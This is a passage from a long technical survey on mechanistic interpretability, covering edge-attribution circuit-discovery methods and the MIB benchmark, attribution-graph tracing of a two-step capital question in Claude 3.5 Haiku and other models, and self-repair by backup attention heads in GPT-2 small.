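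Routes are known to cancel each other in the retina, where some cells respond to edges because inhibition cancels excitation wherever the light is uniform. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues studied a network trained to predict how 36 mouse ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output, fire during natural movies. The network has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, so 256 paths lead to each ganglion cell. Each channel represents a type of cell.

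In the cell examined most closely, inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked, which suggests that inhibition shapes each burst of firing instead of constantly suppressing the cell. During one burst, three of the 256 paths were enough to approximate the pattern of light the cell was responding to, with a correlation of 0.95. Across all 36 cells, the paths' total drive was typically 6.2 times the net output, and inhibition supplied 45 percent of that drive.

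A second network with different starting weights gave nearly the same combinations of paths for the main cell, so the result does not depend on one training run. The evidence about real retinas is weaker. The network's predictions had a median correlation of 0.42 with recordings from ganglion cells, or 0.60 after correcting for noise. The recordings cover only those cells, so checking the paths would require measurements from the cells in between, as with the hidden units of LEMBAS.

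### Scoring connections in language models

Researchers who look for circuits in language models usually work with larger components, such as whole attention heads and the layers of simple units between them (MLP layers). Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain that the graph is dense because each component receives the sum of all earlier components' outputs, which connects it to every later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections.

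The first widely used automatic method was Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), from 2023. It starts at the output and works backwards, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), it removes a connection if the model's performance on the task stays within a set tolerance without it, and keeps the rest. The order of the tests can affect the result because, if either of two connections would be enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. It also has to run the model separately for every connection.

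Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. The researcher chooses a normal input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a counterfactual one, such as "The key on the cabinet". A measure m records how strongly the model prefers the right continuation ("are" over "is"). For a connection from component u to component v, the score in *MIB* (2025), the paper that introduced the field's main benchmark, is

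score(u→v) = (aᵤ − aᵤ′) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

Here aᵤ and aᵤ′ are the outputs of u on the normal and counterfactual inputs. The second factor is the slope of m with respect to v's input. A positive score means the connection helps the model give the right answer. Two forward runs provide all the activations and one backward run provides all the slopes, so three runs replace more than 32,000.

The estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant between the two inputs. For example, a single unit might output max(0, x − 1), with a normal input of 3 and a counterfactual input of 0. Patching the input lowers the output from 2 to 0, a change of 2. The slope at x = 3 is 1, so EAP gives a score of 3. If the two inputs are swapped, the slope at x = 0 is 0, so the score is 0, although patching would change the output by 2.

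A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the example, the slope is 1 for two thirds of the way, so with enough points the score approaches 3 × ⅔ = 2, the correct value. Complete Path Contribution uses the same kind of averaging, which multiplies the amount of computation by the number of points. Hanna and colleagues note that EAP and EAP-IG are both better at ranking connections than at estimating the size of each connection's effect.

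The choice of measure can also make the method fail. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, warns against measuring how far the model's predictions have moved from their original values. Without any intervention this distance is zero, its minimum, so every slope is zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

### Scores that change with the input

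A connection's slope already combines every route from v to the output, so two strong routes that cancel after v can leave the connection with a score near zero. Scores also cancel when researchers add them up over the tokens of a sentence. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They ranked the connections twice, once letting positive and negative scores at different tokens cancel and once adding absolute values. The top 1 percent of connections differed by 17.1 percent between the two rankings, compared with 3.9 percent for the same method on different samples of data. Scoring each position separately gave circuits that performed similarly with far fewer connections.

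The sign of a score can also depend on the examples. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) calculated scores for the same name task on ten samples of the data. For 9.1 percent of the connections, the score was positive in some samples and negative in others. They improved some of their circuits by dropping connections whose sign was unstable.

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, keeping just enough connections to recover 85 percent of the model's performance on each of ten tasks. Average circuit size ranged from 0.71 percent of a model's connections, for making verbs agree with their subjects, to 3 percent, for remembering the colours of objects. Scoring therefore narrows the search considerably, as the interactome does for PathLinker. But the narrowing has to be repeated for each task, because circuits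 for two different tasks typically shared only 11 percent of their combined connections.

### From scores to a connected circuit

The simplest way to choose a circuit is to keep the connections with the highest scores, but some of these may end at a component with no selected route to the output. A common alternative starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection into a component already in the circuit. This resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, except that it compares the scores of individual connections rather than the total lengths of paths. Researchers then prune whatever remains disconnected.

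*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) is closer to PathLinker because it builds the circuit from complete paths. It goes through the connections from highest to lowest absolute score. For each one not yet in the circuit, it finds the path from input to output that contains that connection and has the highest total score, then adds the whole path. Every part of the circuit therefore lies on a path from input to output. MINAR adds scores while PathLinker multiplies probabilities, so an extra connection can raise a path's total in MINAR but can never improve a path's score in PathLinker.

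They tested it on a network trained to calculate shortest distances in a graph. Earlier mathematical work had shown that, with the right training, such a network must implement the Bellman-Ford algorithm, and had predicted a minimal circuit of 10 weights. He and colleagues found this circuit among 18,240 connections with all but one of the scoring methods they tried. It is rare to know the right answer in such a test, but this case was also easy because training had pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. Even ranking the connections by the size of their weights was enough to find the circuit.

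The 2024 paper *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* also applies step-by-step path search to language models. Its method extends paths between learned features, keeps the strongest few at each step and merges them into a graph. Unlike the best-first search, it cannot recover a path that starts weakly and becomes strong later.

Other methods evaluate a whole circuit at once. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) searches for a circuit of limited size whose predictions stay as close as possible to the full model's, which can keep components that matter only in combination. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), Gu, Nair and colleagues found that EAP dropped some cooperating heads in the name task when searching for very small circuits. They instead used EAP to select a promising part of the network and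 then pruned that part. This kept the cooperating heads and was 46 percent faster than the methods they compared it with.

### Benchmark results

The MIB benchmark tests a circuit by patching every component outside the circuit to its counterfactual value. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything patched. The main score, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. The table shows some of the results on hidden test data that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

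| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (averaged over inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Edge selection by Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 | – | – |

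The best methods leave almost no gap on names and arithmetic. The method in the last row is the closest to PathLinker because it scores complete paths from input to output. It matched the best result on GPT-2 but was not much better than random selection in its two tests on larger models.

The benchmark's other score, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness, and higher values are better. The best entry for names in GPT-2 scored 2.43, so its circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model. A circuit can score this high by leaving out connections that work against the right answer, just as the direct paths in the small example gave 4 where the network gave 0. Such a circuit is useful for finding what helps the model, but it misrepresents how the whole model reaches its output.

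Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise both scores for giving a circuit with 1 percent of the components no more weight than one with 50 percent, a size at which nearly every method succeeds. To test whether the model needs the circuit, they also patch the circuit itself and measure how much performance the model loses. Their method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of attention heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, so it can detect a head whose importance is hidden because another takes over when it is removed (self-repair). On five tasks in three models, JuntaLearner did better on the patching test than EAP, EAP-IG and a newer method called Matryoshka Attribution. On MIB's public test data, its circuits also had a smaller circuit-model distance than Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits.

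A circuit can score well without being the only explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) penalised overlap between circuits directly and found faithful circuits for the same task that had little overlap.

### Steiner forests and flows on a computation graph

No published method appears to apply the prize-collecting Steiner forest to the computation graph of a trained network. The nearest is another proposal by Nikankin and colleagues, who replaced the greedy choice of connections with an integer linear program, a method that finds the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. It maximises

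Σ score(e)·x(e)

where x(e) is 1 if connection e is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The circuit may have at most k connections, and every selected component must have a selected connection coming in and another going out, except at the two ends. Since the graph has no loops, these rules place every component on a complete route from input to output.

Like the Steiner forest, this program chooses all the connections together, but it has no prizes for detected components. Such prizes would be of little use when a researcher can read every activation.

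The program found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy method did, but they were hardly more faithful. When combined with a rule that reserves a share of the circuit for positive connections, it reduced the circuit-model distance in four of six tests and increased it in the other two. For names in GPT-2, the distance fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The program was also too slow for larger models. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the problem is inaccurate scores, which even a perfect search cannot correct. Similarly, when reconstructing pathways in cells, the interactome can matter more than the algorithm.

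Flow methods have been applied to Transformers, but for a different purpose. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) scores the importance of a model's inputs by calculating a maximum flow through the model. It shows that this is a special case of minimum-cost flow, the kind of problem ResponseNet solves. Flow cannot be negative in either method, so two routes can add to each other but cannot cancel.

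*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents another method, which finds a circuit and proves that it is the smallest possible. The method looks for blocking sets, groups of components that no working circuit can leave out entirely. The smallest group that contains at least one member of every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. In the three-unit XOR network, a and b are each a blocking set on their own, so the smallest circuit must contain both. The proof assumes that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Cancelling routes can violate this assumption. In the network d = a + b − ab with both inputs at 2, an empty circuit gives the correct output of 0, but adding the direct path from a changes the output to 2.

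## A two-step factual question in a language model

A circuit search selects connections but does not identify what the values passing along them mean. Testing whether a network computed a particular hidden intermediate is easier when the task makes that intermediate easy to guess. One such task is to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The natural way to reach the answer, Austin, is to first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. The intermediate, "Texas", appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

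A language model could also answer "Austin" without representing Texas as an intermediate step. Its training text probably mentions Dallas and Austin together many times, so it may have learned a direct association between the two cities. Or it may use both routes at once.

### What the answers alone can show

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) uses the term "bridge entity" for the item that connects the two facts, here Texas. Output-based tests compare a model's accuracy on each single-step question with its accuracy on the combined question. The model has to answer the combined question immediately, because the intermediate would no longer be hidden if it first wrote "Dallas is in Texas".

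Suppose that a model names the right state for 90 percent of cities and the right capital for 80 percent of states, and that these errors are independent. If it chains the two steps, it should be right 72 percent of the time when asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city. A score of 72 percent would support the two-step route, but a model that had memorised the right capital for 72 percent of the cities would get the same score.

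Matching errors would be stronger evidence of a shared intermediate step. If a model wrongly gives Houston as the capital of Texas, and also answers Houston when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, El Paso or Lubbock, a shared intermediate step would explain the pattern. A separate wrong association for each city would also explain it, but that is less likely.

Researchers can also try to remove questions that have a shortcut. The 2024 paper counts a shortcut as possible when a model can answer correctly from only part of the question. If the model still says Austin when the prompt leaves out Dallas, or the words that connect Dallas to its state, its answer to the full question is weak evidence of two steps. Such filters are never complete, because it is hard to check a whole training corpus for sentences that contain the combined answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent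 Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that earlier work found memorised answers could explain much, though not all, of the success on such questions.

### Training models on invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided the problem by inventing 693 chains of two facts, so no model could have seen the answers before. One chain is "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and the combined question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

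They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on 68,580 questions and answers. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the combined question, so the models could learn to combine two facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test.

The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models also assigned the right answer no more probability than a random answer from another test question.

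One possible cause is the order of the layers that store the two facts. A Transformer runs through its layers once for each token it produces. If the fact about Russ is in layer 20 and the fact about Hay is in layer 10, the model identifies Russ's spouse too late to retrieve her birthplace. If facts were scattered evenly over the layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues still tested this explanation by training Llama on the first facts using only its early layers and on the second facts using only later ones, but its performance stayed close to chance.

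The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They also often succeeded when only one fact was invented. For example, after training on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, because it had learned in its original training who created Python.

This last result is the best evidence that outputs alone provide. The answer about Kevin cannot have been in the original training text, so the model must have combined two facts it learned separately. But the outputs don't show when it combined them. Training on the sentence about Kevin may also have linked Kevin to Python's creator, in which case the model could answer later without computing "Python" as a separate step. The failures are just as hard to interpret. The experiment with Russ and Hay alone would have suggested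 that these models cannot do two steps internally, but the experiment with Kevin shows that this conclusion would be wrong.

### Decoding the intermediate from a layer

The next kind of evidence comes from the activations. A model's final step turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. In 2020, a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies that step to a middle layer's activations instead. The scores give a rough idea of which words the model is close to producing at that point. If "Texas" scores highly in a middle layer and "Austin" only later, the model has probably worked out the state first.

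In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) took activations from a later layer and inserted them at an earlier one, which left more layers for the second step. This corrected some of the models' wrong answers, as one would expect if the models had been identifying the bridge entity too late.

Balesni and colleagues used the logit lens as a training signal, rewarding Llama for making the bridge entity readable at layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the words that describe it. This did not help the model combine two invented facts. The model may not be using "Texas" even when researchers can read it with a lens, just as unit c in the small XOR network carries a readable signal that never affects the output. To find out whether the model uses an intermediate, researchers have to trace its effects and then change it.

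### A replacement model with readable parts

Anthropic did both in two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The method builds on transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input. A transcoder has many more units, called features, than the layer it imitates, but only a few are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports a blind test of 50 random transcoder features, 41 of which had a recognisable pattern. With transcoders, the effect of one feature on a later one is simply the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight that is the same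 for every input.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the original MLP layers with this transcoder gives the replacement model, which only approximates the original. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was about 11.5 percent. The replacement for this smaller model produced the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80 percent confident.

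To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the approximation. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt, but the match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

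The attribution graph describes this corrected model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from node s to node t has the value

A(s→t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total is above a threshold. With made-up numbers, the edges into a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might be:

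| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 4.2 |

A researcher can trace what activated the Texas feature by following its incoming edges. In this example, a seventh of the input comes from error terms, which have no incoming edges, so the method cannot trace it any further.

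Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An automatic step removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. Unlike a graph that scores edges between whole attention heads and layers, this one has a proposed meaning for each node.

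### The routes from Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates a group of features that the researchers call "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group then both activate "say Austin", and all three groups promote the output "Austin".

Positive edges also run directly from the Dallas features to the Austin features, bypassing Texas. Biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop, in which a signal reaches its target both directly and through an intermediate and has the same effect by both routes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut. They found several parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied.

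The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions in Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led Haiku to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

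Some of these results are not independent evidence. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, because the experiment and the graph use the same weights. The real tests are the effects further along, such as whether inhibiting Dallas changes "say Austin" and the final answer. Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on the final answer as the most important evidence, and the method does not determine that effect in advance.

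### Swapping Texas for California

If the answer depends on an intermediate "Texas", replacing "Texas" with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues used a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". The graph for this prompt has the same shape, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

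The prompt still contained the word "Dallas" and nothing about California. General damage to the network might have produced a wrong answer, but it is very unlikely to have produced the capital of the inserted state. The experiment is strong evidence that later parts of the model take a state from these features and look up its capital. Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in places that are not US states, and some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

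The strength of the intervention matters for the interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to activate inserted features well beyond their usual range, and to push inhibited ones below zero instead of just switching them off. They suspect that the chosen features capture only part of each mechanism. A strong push can also hide the direct route, as a small example shows. In two imaginary networks, let Dallas, Texas and California each be 1 when fully active and 0 when absent:

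| | Two-step route stronger | Direct route stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Austin | 2·Texas + Dallas | Texas + 2·Dallas |
| Score for Sacramento | 2·California + Oakland | California + 2·Oakland |
| Normal run: Austin, Sacramento | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Texas off, California at 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Texas off, California at 3 | 1, 6 | 2, 3 |

At normal strength, the swap changes the answer only in the first network. At three times normal strength, it changes the answer in both, although Texas supplies two thirds of the usual score for Austin in one network and one third in the other. A successful swap therefore shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much that route contributes when nobody intervenes.

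### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error terms sometimes hide the important step. When Haiku refused a disguised request to write malware, nearly every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features. In other cases the important step is in the attention weights, which the method takes as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct.

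The cross-layer design can also remove intermediate steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the layer-by-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph omits part of the computation that produces the country.

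Labels are another source of error. The "Texas" group contains several features, one of which responds to Texan law and government. For simple additions, the researchers could check each feature on every possible input, and they found that they had mislabelled a number of features after looking only at text examples. They also could not always predict an intervention's effect from the labels. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

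Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a separate comparison on the 18-layer model, the effects of a perturbation in the original model and in the corrected replacement were fairly similar one layer later, but diverged considerably over further layers. A two-step answer depends on effects that travel through many layers, so the swap in the original model is much better evidence for the Texas step than the graph alone.

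Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations later repeated the analysis on open models. Using a similar prompt with Gemma 2 2B, a fairly weak model, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found Texas features followed by "say Austin" features, and again found shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. They describe an attribution graph as the trace of a single run. It can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin in that run, but it does not directly show how the model generally stores facts about capitals.

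### The same question in individual neurons

In 2026, Arora and colleagues traced the question through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B without replacing the MLP layers, which avoids reconstruction error. Whether each neuron carries a single concept matters less when researchers interpret neurons in groups. The team used 50 questions about state capitals and kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5 percent of the total score of the model's top five answers, except for 12 neurons they excluded by hand.

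For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the Haiku study, although the model and the basic units were different. The researchers knew the earlier groups when they chose the neurons, which makes the match less independent. The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, and every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted its label. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

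A single neuron in layer 23 had a large effect across the whole dataset. Its automatic description was the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", by scaling this neuron between zero and twice its normal value. They take this as evidence that the model converts states to capitals internally. The change fits that account well, because blocking the second step should leave the result of the first. But a simpler possibility is that the scaling removes the request for a capital, so the question becomes "which state contains Dallas?". The model might then answer "Texas" even if it normally reached "Austin" by the direct route.

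Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and labelling. Their program sorts neurons by which input words activate them and which outputs they promote, and then language models write a description of each group. With 64 groups for the capitals data, most had little effect when the researchers set them to zero. A few changed the answer to the Dallas question considerably:

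| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

"Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of the neighbouring state. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group reduced the odds of Austin about 25-fold, from about 28:1 to 1.1:1, but Austin was still the most likely answer. The direct route might account for this, or the group might not include all the neurons that carry "Texas", or other neurons might have compensated for the removal. The result is also weak evidence about either step on its own, because the program put Dallas and Texas in the same group.

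### Comparison with experiments in cells

A rescue experiment is a standard way to check that a protein is responsible for an effect. Biologists silence the protein, see that the response disappears, and then supply a version that the silencing method cannot reach. To rescue CFTR in the Wnt pathway, for example, they would silence it with short pieces of RNA and add a CFTR gene whose messenger RNA does not match those pieces. If the response returns to normal, the missing protein caused the change, rather than a side effect of the silencing RNA.

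A rescue shows that a protein is needed, but not that it carries the signal, because some proteins only have to be present. Santos and colleagues concluded that protein kinase C enables the positive feedback on RAF without being part of the loop, so a rescue of protein kinase C could succeed even though it doesn't carry the signal.

The Texas swap is closer to a substitution experiment, in which biologists replace a protein with a relative that acts on different targets, or give a receptor a new outer part so that it responds to a different ligand. If the cell's response changes to match, the component helps determine what that response is. Similarly, the swap could not have changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" if the feature only had to be active for the model to answer. Unlike a rescue, the swap therefore shows that the intermediate carries the information about which state it is.

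A rescue provides stronger evidence when it restores a component to its normal level. Adding far more protein than a cell usually makes may create effects that never occur naturally, and so may strongly activating a California feature. Neither experiment shows that the component is the only one that could play its role. In Yavuz's tests on other two-step questions, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could often each change the answer.

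A rescue experiment in the network could measure how much of Dallas's effect goes through Texas. The researcher would inhibit the Dallas features, which also weakens the Texas features, and then restore only the Texas features to their normal values. The score for Austin, normally 3, would recover to 2 in the first imaginary network but only to 1 in the second, so this experiment distinguishes two networks that the strong swap does not. In a real language model, later components might compensate for the missing Dallas signal, which would make the direct route look weaker than it is.

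## Removing attention heads from GPT-2: why parts cannot always be disturbed alone

GPT-2 small provides a clear example of later components compensating for a missing signal. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how this model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they removed the attention heads that supply the name, the model still ranked "Mary" above "John". Such results seem to support the objection that nobody can perturb a network's components separately.

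### How the model picks the right name

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, in 12 layers of 12. Wang and colleagues found 26 that are mainly responsible for its performance on this task. Together they find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred and record where. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the three name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

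The team found these heads by path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, only along chosen routes through the network. They identified the name movers by patching the routes that lead directly to the network's output, then worked backwards from there. They also found two heads that counteract the name movers by lowering the score of whichever name they attend to.

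The team measured success by subtracting the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 in the intact model, which scored the right name higher in 99.3 percent of sentences.

### Eight backups for three heads

The researchers then ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about the correct name but keeps whatever such sentences have in common. The score difference fell by only 5 percent.

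Path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads were now supplying the name. The team called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Four of them had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the rest had behaved differently, for instance by attending equally to both names.

The ablation was selective in the sense that modular response analysis requires, but a selective perturbation doesn't stop the rest of the system from changing. Its total effect therefore doesn't measure what the perturbed part normally contributes. Someone who measured only the total effect of this ablation would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

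Biologists face the same problem when one gene compensates for another. Santos and colleagues silenced related kinases in pairs because either member of a pair could stand in for the other. A cell that has lost a protein may also start to make more of a related one. An ablated network's weights stay fixed, so it can compensate only within a single run, through connections it already had. A researcher can therefore record the whole reaction or block it by holding later heads at their original values.

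The circuit was still incomplete with the backups included, although it reproduced 87 percent of the full model's score difference. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two usually still agreed. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the original score difference.

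### How much of the loss is restored

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a player plays, and replaced one attention layer's output at a time with that layer's output from another prompt (resample ablation). They then compared the total change in the score of the model's top answer with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer adds to that score without going through later layers.

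When the team ablated a middle layer, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The two would match if no later layer reacted. The size of the direct effect was most closely related to the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variation.

Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer and now lowered it less. At layer 23, the MLP layers accounted for nearly all of the compensation.

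Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, which trains a network to work with some of its units switched off. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. For the model Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens. They defined self-repair as

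self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating the head raised the right token's score.

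Part of this repair needs no reaction from any other head or neuron. A Transformer adds up the outputs of its components and divides the sum by its overall size before calculating the scores. Ablating a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. If r is the old size divided by the new one, an ablation in the last layer gives

change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

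If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio r is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The division alone therefore seems to have repaired more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to this effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied a different task and found that the effect explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. Its importance therefore seems to depend on the task and on how researchers measure compensation.

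### Removing parts together

Ablating one component at a time can miss a backup completely. Here is a small network with one input, x, and three hidden units:

a = x

b = max(0, x − 2a)

c = max(0, a − 2x)

output = a + b + c

When x is 1, a is 1 and the other two units are zero. The table shows what happens when an experimenter sets units to zero.

| Units set to zero | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
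| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| c | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |
| a and c | 1 |
| b and c | 1 |

Unit a produces the whole output in a normal run, yet removing any single unit leaves the output unchanged. Units b and c look the same in the intact network because both are zero, have the same outgoing weight and can be removed without effect. The difference between them appears once unit a is removed, because b then supplies the whole output.

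Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component to any score based only on measurements of each component in the intact model. Their own method starts from a set of heads that the researcher already knows to be important. For every other head u, it calculates

growth(u) = size of u's effect after removing the known set − size of u's effect in the intact model

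In the small network, with a as the known set, the growth is positive for b and zero for c.

The team removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads by growth. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. This comparison favours methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers.

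A control gives better evidence that the method finds backups for particular heads. Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen for being at a similar depth and doing similar damage when removed. The probability was then only about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. When they removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their original outputs, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. Removing the name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

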